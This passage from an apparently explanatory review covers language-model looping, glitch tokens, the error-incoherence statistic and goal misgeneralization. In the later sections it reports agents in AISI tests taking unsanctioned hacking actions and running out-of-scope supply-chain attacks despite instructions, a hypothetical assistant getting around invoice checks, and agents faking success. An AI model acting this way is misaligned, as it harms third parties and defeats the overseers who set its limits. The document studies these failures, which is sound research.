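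Pipis and colleagues trained a network on this task with five branches, and it behaved much as the calculation predicts. With greedy decoding it reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. The loops almost disappeared when the branches were shorter, which made the correct one easier to learn. The researchers call this effect "risk aversion", but their proof assumes only that the learner spreads its probability over options it can't distinguish, not that it has a preference.

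Their second cause, a small bias in the learned probabilities, can produce loops even without a hard choice. When they changed the training examples so that all five branches were equally likely, the network learned almost the right probabilities but slightly favoured the same one or two branches each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing the same wrong branch, and the network solved only 44% of the problems. When the training examples slightly favoured branches the walker had not yet visited, the loops disappeared and the network solved every problem.

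Very little exposure to loops was enough to produce self-reinforcement. When one training example in 1,000 showed a walker going back and forth forever, the network's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 once a loop began. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, in areas such as long division, square roots, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguished loops of digits from loops of statements. The table gives their results for some of the models.

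| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (open, reasoning) | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (open, reasoning) | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base (the same model before reasoning training) | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Loops of statements seem to come with reasoning training, while loops of digits occur in every type of model. The Gemini and Claude models did not loop on two established benchmarks of hard questions, so the rates in the table describe tasks that researchers chose because they cause trouble. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but loops of digits still occurred at temperature 1.

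Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's size and its tendency to loop, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Duan and colleagues' figures partly reconcile the two findings. Three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained on answers from its larger R1 model, looped less often as size increased, in 62%, 56% and 50% of problems. Three Qwen3 models of similar sizes looped in 27% to 31% of problems, and most of the loops in the larger ones consisted of digits.

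Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences of each answer by the network's internal activity. They found that in loops of statements, the activity often started to cycle through the same groups before any sentence repeated. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became frequent at this stage, as the model went back over a problem it couldn't solve. Once exact repetition began, the next token became almost certain.

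Models that read scanned documents loop too. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, counted pages on which a model reached its length limit while repeating text. On 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, the rate was 1.4% for olmOCR-2-7B, 22% for DeepSeek-OCR and 34% for the general-purpose model Gemma-3-4B. The researchers work for a company that develops such software, and they did not measure the rates of commercial rivals. Training on correct transcriptions alone cut Gemma's rate to 16% but raised that of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 0.6% to 3.2%. A further stage of training, which used looping output as examples of what not to write, reduced these rates to 4.0% and 1.4%.

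### Loops in agents that use tools

The web agents that pressed the same useless button several times were looping in their actions. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop in an agent as a repeated tool call that returns the same result as before and so gives the agent no new information. In its tests on tasks that need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its whole history, and in 57.3% when the software summarised the history to save space.

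To see why, the researchers rebuilt 300 of the agent's histories and deleted the most recent tool call and its result. The agent then repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was still there. But missing records do not explain every loop. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, and summaries that listed every past action barely reduced the loop rate.

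On average across the six models that Chen and colleagues compared, 59.5% of looping runs failed, against 33.4% of other runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 48% and 12%. Harder tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so the researchers' training experiment is better evidence of whether loops cause failure. They trained each agent to prefer the action that had eventually ended a loop over the looping action. This reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. In the larger Qwen3-32B, loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. For the smaller model, then, loops were mostly a symptom of being unable to do the task.

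Reported rates of repetition depend heavily on the definition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts only identical calls in three or more consecutive turns, and found them in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. *TIDE* (2026) measures the share of actions that repeat the cycle just before them. The share was 63.3% for Mistral-7B and 32.0% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a simple game about crossing a frozen lake. It was 0.2% or less for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five environments, but another large model, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, reached about 9% in two of them. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) also found repetition in successful runs, and treats it as a sign that an agent may need help rather than proof of failure.

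Sometimes the loop is in the software around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for code that could call a model forever, for example by retrying whenever it cannot interpret the reply. It reported 74 potential cases. A better model might trigger such a loop less often, but the fault is a missing limit in the code and does not involve the model's targets.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

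Some erratic output comes from a single odd entry in the model's vocabulary. Developers usually choose the vocabulary before they train the model, by collecting character strings that are common in a large body of text. If they then train the model on different or more carefully filtered text, some of these strings may almost never appear in it. The network represents each vocabulary entry, or token, as a list of numbers and learns useful values from examples. A token with no examples keeps values close to its random starting ones, so the rest of the network receives an input it has never learned to use.

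Rumbelow and Watkins made these anomalous tokens, also called glitch tokens, widely known in 2023. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat one of them, the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp, the model answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins found such tokens by looking for ones whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model, were unusually close to the average for the whole vocabulary.

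Land and Bartolo automated the search for anomalous tokens in 2024, using the part of the network that scores each token as a possible next word. Training raises a token's score when it is the correct next word and lowers it otherwise. Tokens that never appear in the training data only have their scores lowered, so they end up with similar weights in this part of the network. The method ranks the vocabulary by similarity to tokens known to be unused, then checks the top candidates by asking the model to repeat them.

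An anomalous token puts a model off-distribution in the middle of an otherwise ordinary sentence. The model can still repeat nearly every other string, and its wrong answer serves no apparent goal. A tester can check the cause by inserting a hyphen in the middle of the string, which makes the tokenizer split it into different and probably familiar tokens. If the model then copies the string correctly, the error did not come from a failure to copy or to understand the request.

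### Is repetition a goal?

A model that keeps repeating "knead the dough" produces output consistent with the goal of writing that phrase as often as possible. A tester can check whether it has this goal by replacing the last fifty copies with three copies of another sentence. A model with the phrase as its target should return to it, while a model that copies recent text should repeat the new sentence. The results of Xu and colleagues favour copying, because the model became more likely to repeat whatever they supplied, including strings of random words.

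If each repeat has a probability of 0.99, a loop will usually last dozens of rounds even under random sampling, so its persistence is not good evidence that the behaviour has a target.

The length of the goal's description also matters. In bits, that length is the base-2 logarithm of one over the description's probability. If the phrase is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, naming it takes 4 × log₂ 50,000, or about 62 bits. But if ordinary writing would produce the phrase in a bread recipe one time in 30, its first appearance takes only about 5 bits, and the rule "copy the last four tokens" predicts the rest. The same rule also covers loops on other phrases, each of which would need a new goal.

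A simpler goal would be "repeat whatever was written last", but that only restates the copying rule. A model with that goal should also start repeating after its first sentence, and this one wrote two sensible steps first. At best, the goal explains the behaviour only as well as the habit does, which is enough to make the behaviour targetless under the definition used here. Repetition alone doesn't show that behaviour is targetless, though. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever, so a model that writes them over and over may be answering the question correctly.

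Agent loops are more varied. An agent that repeats a search because it has lost the record of the first one is behaving sensibly given what it can see. It has a target but no memory of the search, so its failure is a case of partial competence. Loops in which the record is still visible are closer to targetless. Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, yet Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. A system with a target would look for another way round the blocker, but this agent mostly kept proposing old calls, so its persistence does not suggest that it was pursuing a target.

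An agent that solved a mechanical puzzle box gives weaker evidence of the same kind. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found that the agent looped less when its observations were noisier, and succeeded less often when it looped more (a correlation of −0.69). Noise makes successive inputs less alike, which should disrupt a habit more than it disrupts the pursuit of a goal. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a more controlled test, which starts an agent after it has already repeated an action three or six times and records whether it changes course.

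Invented facts are the borderline case, because they respond to disturbances much as behaviour with a target would. The inventions change to suit the topic, so a list of colours gets more colours. When Ivgi and colleagues told models trained to follow instructions to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them invented more. The target "produce a complete-looking answer" describes all this well, but so does the habit of writing a likely next word, which is what training originally rewarded.

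A further test by Ivgi and colleagues shows that the right label can depend on the model. They gave models without instruction training three sample lists that each ended after the correct answers and moved on to a new topic. The Llama models then often moved on too, while Pythia and OLMo mostly kept inventing answers. If the intended goal is to state only what the model knows, a Llama model that invents a colour was capable of stopping, so its failure comes close to goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it. The same error in Pythia looks more like a missing skill. If the intended goal is instead to name the right colours, a model that never learned them has a capability failure, however fluent its answer.

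## Failures that differ from run to run

The model that got stuck on "knead the dough" wrote the whole recipe when the user asked again. Language models often fail this way. The same request can produce a good answer in one run, a bad one in the next and a different bad one after that, because decoding usually samples tokens at random and small changes to a prompt can change the answer. To describe such a failure, a tester has to repeat the task many times and measure how much of the error stays the same across runs.

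### Bias and variance in repeated attempts

Statisticians split the error of any set of repeated attempts into bias and variance. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has a bias, while one whose readings scatter evenly around the true weight has variance.

To apply this to a multiple-choice question, a tester writes each answer as a list of numbers. If there are three options and the first is correct, the correct answer y is (1, 0, 0), and a model that picks the second option gives (0, 1, 0). Averaging a model's answers a over many attempts gives ā, which shows how often it picks each option. With squared error, the split is

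average of |a − y|² = |ā − y|² + average of |a − ā|²

where |a − y|² means the squared differences between the two lists, added up. The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the bias (strictly, the squared bias) and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

A model that always picks the second option has the average answer (0, 1, 0). This differs from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0), by 1 in two places, so the bias is 2. The variance is 0 because the model's answer never changes. A model that answers correctly half the time and splits the rest evenly between the two wrong options has the average answer (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Its bias is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, and its variance is 1 − (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.625. The total error is 1, so its error-incoherence is 0.625.

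| How the model answers | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct half the time, otherwise either wrong option | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Correct half the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any of the three options at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Correct nine times in ten, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

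On a single question, a model that commits to one option at each attempt has an error-incoherence at least as high as the share of attempts it gets right. The random guesser scores 0.5, while the model that is right nine times in ten scores 0.9. A high value therefore doesn't mean the model is behaving at random.

When there are many questions, the tester averages the bias and the variance over all of them before dividing, so error-incoherence depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose two models are each wrong in one attempt in ten. The first always answers nine of ten questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second is wrong in one attempt in ten on every question, and each time it errs on a given question it picks the same wrong option, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

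### The hot mess hypothesis

Interest in this ratio grew out of a disagreement about how very capable AI systems will fail. In an essay, the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears of an AI relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal assume that smarter systems are more coherent, meaning that their behaviour fits one consistent set of goals. He proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argued this partly because language models that did something unexpected almost never had a clear goal of their own, and their behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and on the random seed.

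To test the idea, he recruited 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entries between them, with one person each covering machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody knew the hypothesis or ranked the entries on both scales. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters also judged machine learning models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

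The raters agreed well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. He also suggested that people may find it harder to see what a clever creature is trying to do, which would undermine the results. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because observers understand fewer of its actions.

A system can also become less coherent without becoming less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rose from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction fell from 0.8 to 0.4, effective capability would still rise from 8 to 40.

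### Measuring the errors of reasoning models

Sohl-Dickstein was also one of the researchers who later tried to replace these judgements with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, calculated error-incoherence for models that were current in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They used four kinds of existing test:

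- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.
- MMLU, a broader set of multiple-choice exam questions.
- SWE-Bench, in which an agent has to fix faults in real software and automatic tests check the result.
- Questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected, with one answer labelled as the safe one.

The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question. For the exam questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts at each. For SWE-Bench, they ran each model 30 times on all 500 tasks and recorded which tests passed in each run. Their main results use a logarithmic version of the split, but they report the same pattern with squared error.

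Longer reasoning was associated with higher error-incoherence on every test and for every frontier model. Bias and variance both rose on the questions where models reasoned longest, but variance rose faster. When asked one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every sample, though Hägele and colleagues chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

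Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for that. When these attempts were split at the median amount of reasoning, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. The same difference appeared on SWE-Bench between runs with many actions and runs with few.

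#### Model size

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions, grouped by how long one of the models reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the questions that needed little reasoning and higher error-incoherence on those that needed the most. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly in the hardest group.

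Error-incoherence can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 1 on some hard questions, and a larger model has a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.8. The larger model's error-incoherence is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for the small model.

Hägele and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other families of open models. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family also tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

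#### A network trained to be an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the goal exactly. An optimiser is a procedure that searches for the best value of something, and theirs searched for the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl-shaped surface by moving downhill in steps of fixed length. They recorded 20,000 of its runs and trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy its steps. They then started each network from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own from each.

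Error incoherence rose as the trajectories got longer, and larger networks reduced bias much more than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

This variance came from the starting points, unlike the variance on the exam questions. The networks used greedy decoding, so each would have taken the same path if started twice from the same point. The smaller networks also levelled off at a lower error-incoherence, because they eventually lost the ability to follow the right path and got stuck. A stuck network can therefore look as if it is consistently pursuing a wrong goal, since its error-incoherence is low.

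#### Averaging several answers

Combining independent attempts reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times, giving a probability for every option each time, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same.

In the three-option example, the model that was right half the time had a bias of 0.375 and a variance of 0.625. Averaging four of its answers would cut the variance to about 0.16 and the error-incoherence to 0.29. Averaging 32 would cut them to 0.02 and 0.05, and would reduce the total error from 1 to 0.39. Most of the remaining error is bias, which averaging cannot remove.

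An agent usually can't do this because, as Hägele and colleagues note, the state of the world typically can't be reset between attempts. It can draft an email 32 times, but once it has sent one, it has to continue from there.

### Whether long reasoning causes the inconsistency

Comparing attempts at the same question makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out other features of the question. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one option, while a long argument can support several. Any model's long attempts at these questions would vary more than its short ones, even if length had no effect on the model.

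The model's uncertainty could also cause both the longer reasoning and the inconsistency. A model that is uncertain between two options might reason for longer and also give different answers on different runs. In that case, the longer reasoning would not cause the inconsistency.

One of Hägele and colleagues' results fits this explanation better than the idea that longer reasoning itself makes errors less consistent. Some developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may reason before it answers. Raising the budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. By contrast, errors became much less consistent when a model happened to reason for longer. Budgets may also change how a model reasons. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets give models more chance to go back and correct mistakes, but developers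 don't publish how budgets work.

They offer two general reasons to expect inconsistency anyway, though they did not test either. One is that random errors accumulate over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them. This is true, but consistent errors can accumulate faster. Suppose each of a robot's steps strays at random by 1 cm and also leans 0.1 cm to the left. After n steps, the variance is n and the squared bias is 0.01n², so error-incoherence is 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.5 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. For error-incoherence to rise with length, something has to limit the consistent error while the random error grows. A system that has roughly the right target but executes its plans unreliably might behave like this, which is how Hägele and colleagues interpret their small networks.

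The other reason is that language models belong to the class of systems that change over time, and optimisers of a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small part of that class. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies, in a passage its author had Claude Opus 4.5 write, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, and that training finds them because it searches for them. This seems right. When developers are deliberately training models to complete long tasks, the rarity of optimisers is weak evidence about whether training will produce one.

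### What the ratio leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what most people mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 0.999, although it hardly ever makes an error. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0.

Hägele and colleagues chose the ratio partly because they wanted to know what kind of errors a model makes, regardless of how many. That is reasonable, but a reader who sees a model's failures called "incoherent" will probably picture confused behaviour, and the ratio doesn't measure confusion within a run. A model that decodes greedily and always falls into the same loop has no target, yet all of its error is bias. An agent that drifts from its assigned goal in the same way every time also has low error-incoherence.

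Bias is an equally poor guide to whether a system has a wrong goal, since a model that has misremembered a formula will make the same mistake every time. The post makes this point about the small networks, whose bias came from a lack of ability and not from a propensity to seek something else. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their tests. In tasks where developers specify the objective badly, they expect it to dominate as models improve, because better models would reduce the other errors but not this one.

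The post's author also objects to how the paper reported its results on model size. The abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but by the author's count, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. The author accepts that the paper could fairly have reported that error-incoherence rose with task length.

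Variance also combines faults that need different repairs, so Hägele and colleagues' statistic gives one number for all of them. For example, a coding agent might sometimes delete a customer's data despite a warning not to. In some runs, the warning may have come so early in the task that it no longer influenced the agent. In others, the agent may never have opened the file that contained the warning. In still others, it may have weighed the warning against an instruction to free up disk space and chosen wrongly. A tester could tell these apart by repeating the warning just before the decision, or by prompting the agent to look for relevant files first. Failures that persist after both changes are more likely to reflect the agent's priorities.

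A commenter replying under the post on behalf of the paper's authors accepted some of the criticism. The commenter said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the paper measured. The reply listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The commenter also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and promised a revision.

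The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still calls the ratio "incoherence", but a later version of the paper calls it "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post, which now says that intelligence and error-incoherence are inconsistently related and that the link with reasoning length is their most robust finding. The revision is incomplete, since one caption still says that larger systems are often more incoherent in their errors. The summary at the top also still contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", which encourages the interpretation that the reply was meant to correct.

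### An unintended goal in a minority of runs

The statistic is most misleading when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in only some runs. Suppose an assistant pays a company's invoices correctly in 95 runs out of 100. In the other five, it sets out to pay one favoured supplier early and succeeds, getting around each check in its way. Each of those five runs fits the usual description of goal misgeneralization.

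If the tester records each run as correct or incorrect, the bias is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 and the variance is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the error-incoherence is 0.95. An assistant that crashed in five runs out of 100 would get the same score. The related errors in this example all occur within single runs, which is one of the kinds of coherence that the authors said in their reply they had not studied.

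The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to its August 2026 *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so the rate does not apply to the models that the public uses. It had not told the agents to avoid such actions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

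The overall rate of 8% across the 122 runs mixes chance with differences between models and the influence of one run on another. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Some of the runs were also connected, because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online.

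AISI attributes the behaviour to agents that persistently pursued the task it had set them. How far they would go to complete it was unintended. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the agents' behaviour fits the goal "solve the challenge by any route" but not "solve it within the limits of the test".

In September 2026, AISI reported a second set of rates, from a simulation in which no real system was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The filters were off again. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. AISI's main reservation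 is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

AISI did not calculate error-incoherence, but the rates determine it if each run counts as either staying in scope or completing an attack.

| Share of runs with an attack | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (hypothetical) | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 6.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.008 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
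| 29.2% (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 100% (hypothetical) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the error counts as variance for both models. In each completed attack, the model took many steps towards one result, which random behaviour would be very unlikely to produce. The high variance shares in the last column therefore don't show that the models were failing more or less at random.

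Recording outcomes in more detail helps a little. If a model failed in 29.2% of runs and each failure was different, its error-incoherence would be about 0.85, compared with 0.71 if all its failures had the same outcome. But this difference depends on how the tester categorizes outcomes. Examining the failed runs is more informative. A tester can check whether they were heading for the same result and use the disturbance test within each one.

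Differences between runs may also have a cause that the tester has overlooked. Suppose a tester tries two assistants in ten settings, ten times each. The first pursues an unintended goal in every run in three of the settings and never in the other seven. The second pursues it in three runs out of ten in every setting. If the tester pools all the runs, both assistants have an error-incoherence of 0.7. But anyone who knows what the three settings have in common can predict when the first assistant will fail, and a developer with that knowledge could probably reproduce the failure at will. Hägele and colleagues pooled samples from ten different prompts in this way for their exam results, although they also counted separately how often models changed their answers when the prompt changed and when the same prompt was repeated.

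AISI found a partial cause of this sort in a number of its summer runs, where a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because some agents behaved the same way with the instructions they needed. In the September simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Whether a run ended in an attack may therefore have depended partly on how the model interpreted that ambiguous reply.

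Sohl-Dickstein argued that incoherent systems are less likely to surprise their developers, because their faults will be obvious at every stage of development. This argument is less convincing for a goal that appears in only a few runs. If a goal appears in 6.3% of runs, there is a 14% chance that 30 independent runs will contain no example of it. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 74%. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples per question were enough for stable averages over a whole test, but they note that the figures for individual questions keep changing as more samples are drawn and rare answers appear.

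## How common mixed and targetless failures are

The measured rate of a failure depends on what testers count. In AISI's hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned action in 8% of runs, but two of the seven models (29%) did so at least once.

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 tasks and runs each one 20 times. The agent fails in 25% of the runs. In 5% of the runs, it fails because it wandered off the task, so wandering causes 20% of the failures. If chance alone decides which runs go wrong, the agent wanders at least once in about 64% of the tasks. If every company that uses the agent has the same model, 100% of deployed systems can fail this way.

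Nobody has published a representative sample of deployed systems, so the last kind of figure does not exist. The other figures depend on which situations the tester picks and how well training covered them.

### The coin sweep

In the coin game, the rate of goal misgeneralization depended heavily on training coverage. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed at random. They then tested each agent in levels where the coin's position was always random, and counted how often it missed the coin and ran on to the end. As noted earlier, random coins in 2% of training levels were enough to reduce this count greatly. Larger shares reduced it further.

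Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures in the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, and wrong-goal failures in the altered levels. They did not count agents that died or got stuck in the altered levels, though any mixed failures outside the training distribution would be among them. For example, an agent that runs past the coin and dies before the end has the wrong target and has lost a skill, but it appears in neither count.

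For example, suppose an agent gets the coin in 30 of 100 altered levels, misses it and reaches the end in 50, and dies or gets stuck in 20. Suppose it dies or gets stuck in 5 of 100 training levels. The published measures would be 50% for wrong goals and 5% for lost capability, and would leave out the 20 altered levels where the agent died or got stuck. In the real experiment, the number of such failures may be small, since moving the coin does not add new obstacles. A count of all three outcomes in the altered levels would show how many there were.

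### Why published examples look clean

Langosco and colleagues designed their experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from lost capability. Shah and colleagues required both a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task and clear capabilities that the model visibly kept in the new setting.

These requirements are sensible for showing that a failure exists, but they exclude nearly all mixed and targetless failures. We therefore can't infer from the published examples what share of failures are clean. If clean wrong-goal failures were 5% of all failures, and researchers were 19 times as likely to publish a clean failure as any other, half of the published examples would be clean.

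Even so, some of the chosen examples are not clear cases. Of the five that Shah and colleagues present, two involve agents whose goals were somewhere between the intended one and the wrong one. These were the shield collector and an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the second agent got better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of its environment, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some. The behavior in a third example, the model that asked "What's 6?", can be explained by a fixed habit as well as by a goal.

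The two remaining examples are the agent that followed its partner in the wrong order and InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave informative answers even when they were harmful. Shah and colleagues found both failures in existing systems rather than building them for the purpose, so clean cases do occur naturally. How many untidy failures occurred alongside them is unknown.

### Hand-labelled failures of language-model agents

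Studies of language-model agents have less of this problem, because the researchers collect failed runs first and work out the causes afterwards. They usually report how well the people labelling the runs agreed, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two people agree on 90% of runs and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8.

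Three studies give usable shares:

- Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 200 runs of seven systems in which several agents work together, for example as a simulated software company. They used 14 labels, and one run could receive several.
- Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. (This Zhao did not write the thesis on planning agents described earlier.) A language model drafted the labels, and two people read every run and made the final decisions. Each run got one root cause, and one label for what the agent mostly did once the run was beyond saving.
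- Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, examined 170 failed runs in settings such as online retail, cloud-service incidents and web research. Each run got one label, for the first error from which the agent never recovered.

| | Cemri and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Barke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages are shares of | All labels | Failed runs | Failed runs |
| Repeated steps | 17.1% | 15% (after the run was lost) | No label |
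| Lost or neglected goal | 7.2% left the task, 11.0% disobeyed its specification | 14.9% neglected a stated requirement | 24% broke instructions or the agreed plan |
| Stopping early | 7.8% | 18% (after the run was lost) | No label |
| Pursuing a wrong goal | No label | No label | 8% misread the user's goal |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.78–0.94 | 0.89 |

The last column combines four groups of tasks whose failures differed a lot. Misreading the user's goal accounted for 15.4% of failures in online retail and none in cloud incidents.

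The first column cannot be compared directly with the others because its percentages are shares of labels, not of runs. All 14 of Cemri and colleagues' percentages match a total of 601 labels, or about three per run, of which 103 would be for step repetition. *MAD*, the larger dataset released with this set of labels, records only whether each label applies to each run. If Cemri and colleagues counted the same way, about half of their runs contained repeated steps, even though repetition made up only 17% of the labels. Another diagram in their paper, probably from an earlier stage of the work, shows repetition at 11.5%.

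The system's design also affects the shares. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition, lost conversation history and conversation resets don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context. Those three labels make up 22.8% of Cemri and colleagues' total.

### Moving the ambiguous cases

None of these labels exactly matches a type in the earlier table. As with the looping agents described earlier, repeating a step may be targetless behaviour or partial competence, depending on whether the agent can still see its first attempt. Leaving the task is goal drift if the agent began on it, but the same label could cover an agent that misunderstood the task from the start. Stopping early may mean that the agent has lost the ability to tell when a task is finished, or it may be a reasonable response to a hopeless run.

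Barke and colleagues describe one of their labels, "intent–plan misalignment", in two different ways. Their definition covers an agent that misinterprets the user's goal, which suggests a wrong target. To distinguish it from a neighbouring label, they describe an agent that forms the wrong plan from the correct intent, which suggests a planning error.

The next table gives a low and a high count of failures in which a wrong, unstable or missing target may have played a part.

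| Study | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 7%: only leaving the task counts | 49%: disobeying the specification, repeating steps and acting against one's own reasoning also count |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0%: only root causes count, and neglecting a requirement is a lapse of memory | 45%: neglect counts, and so do runs that the agent mostly spent repeating itself or faking success |
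| Barke and colleagues | 0%: misreading a goal and breaking a plan are both lost skills | 32%: both are problems with the target |

The 45% assumes that no run falls into two of the counted groups, so the true figure under that reading would be somewhat lower. Both ends of each range are defensible, and the choice between them affects the estimate far more than any disagreement among the labellers.

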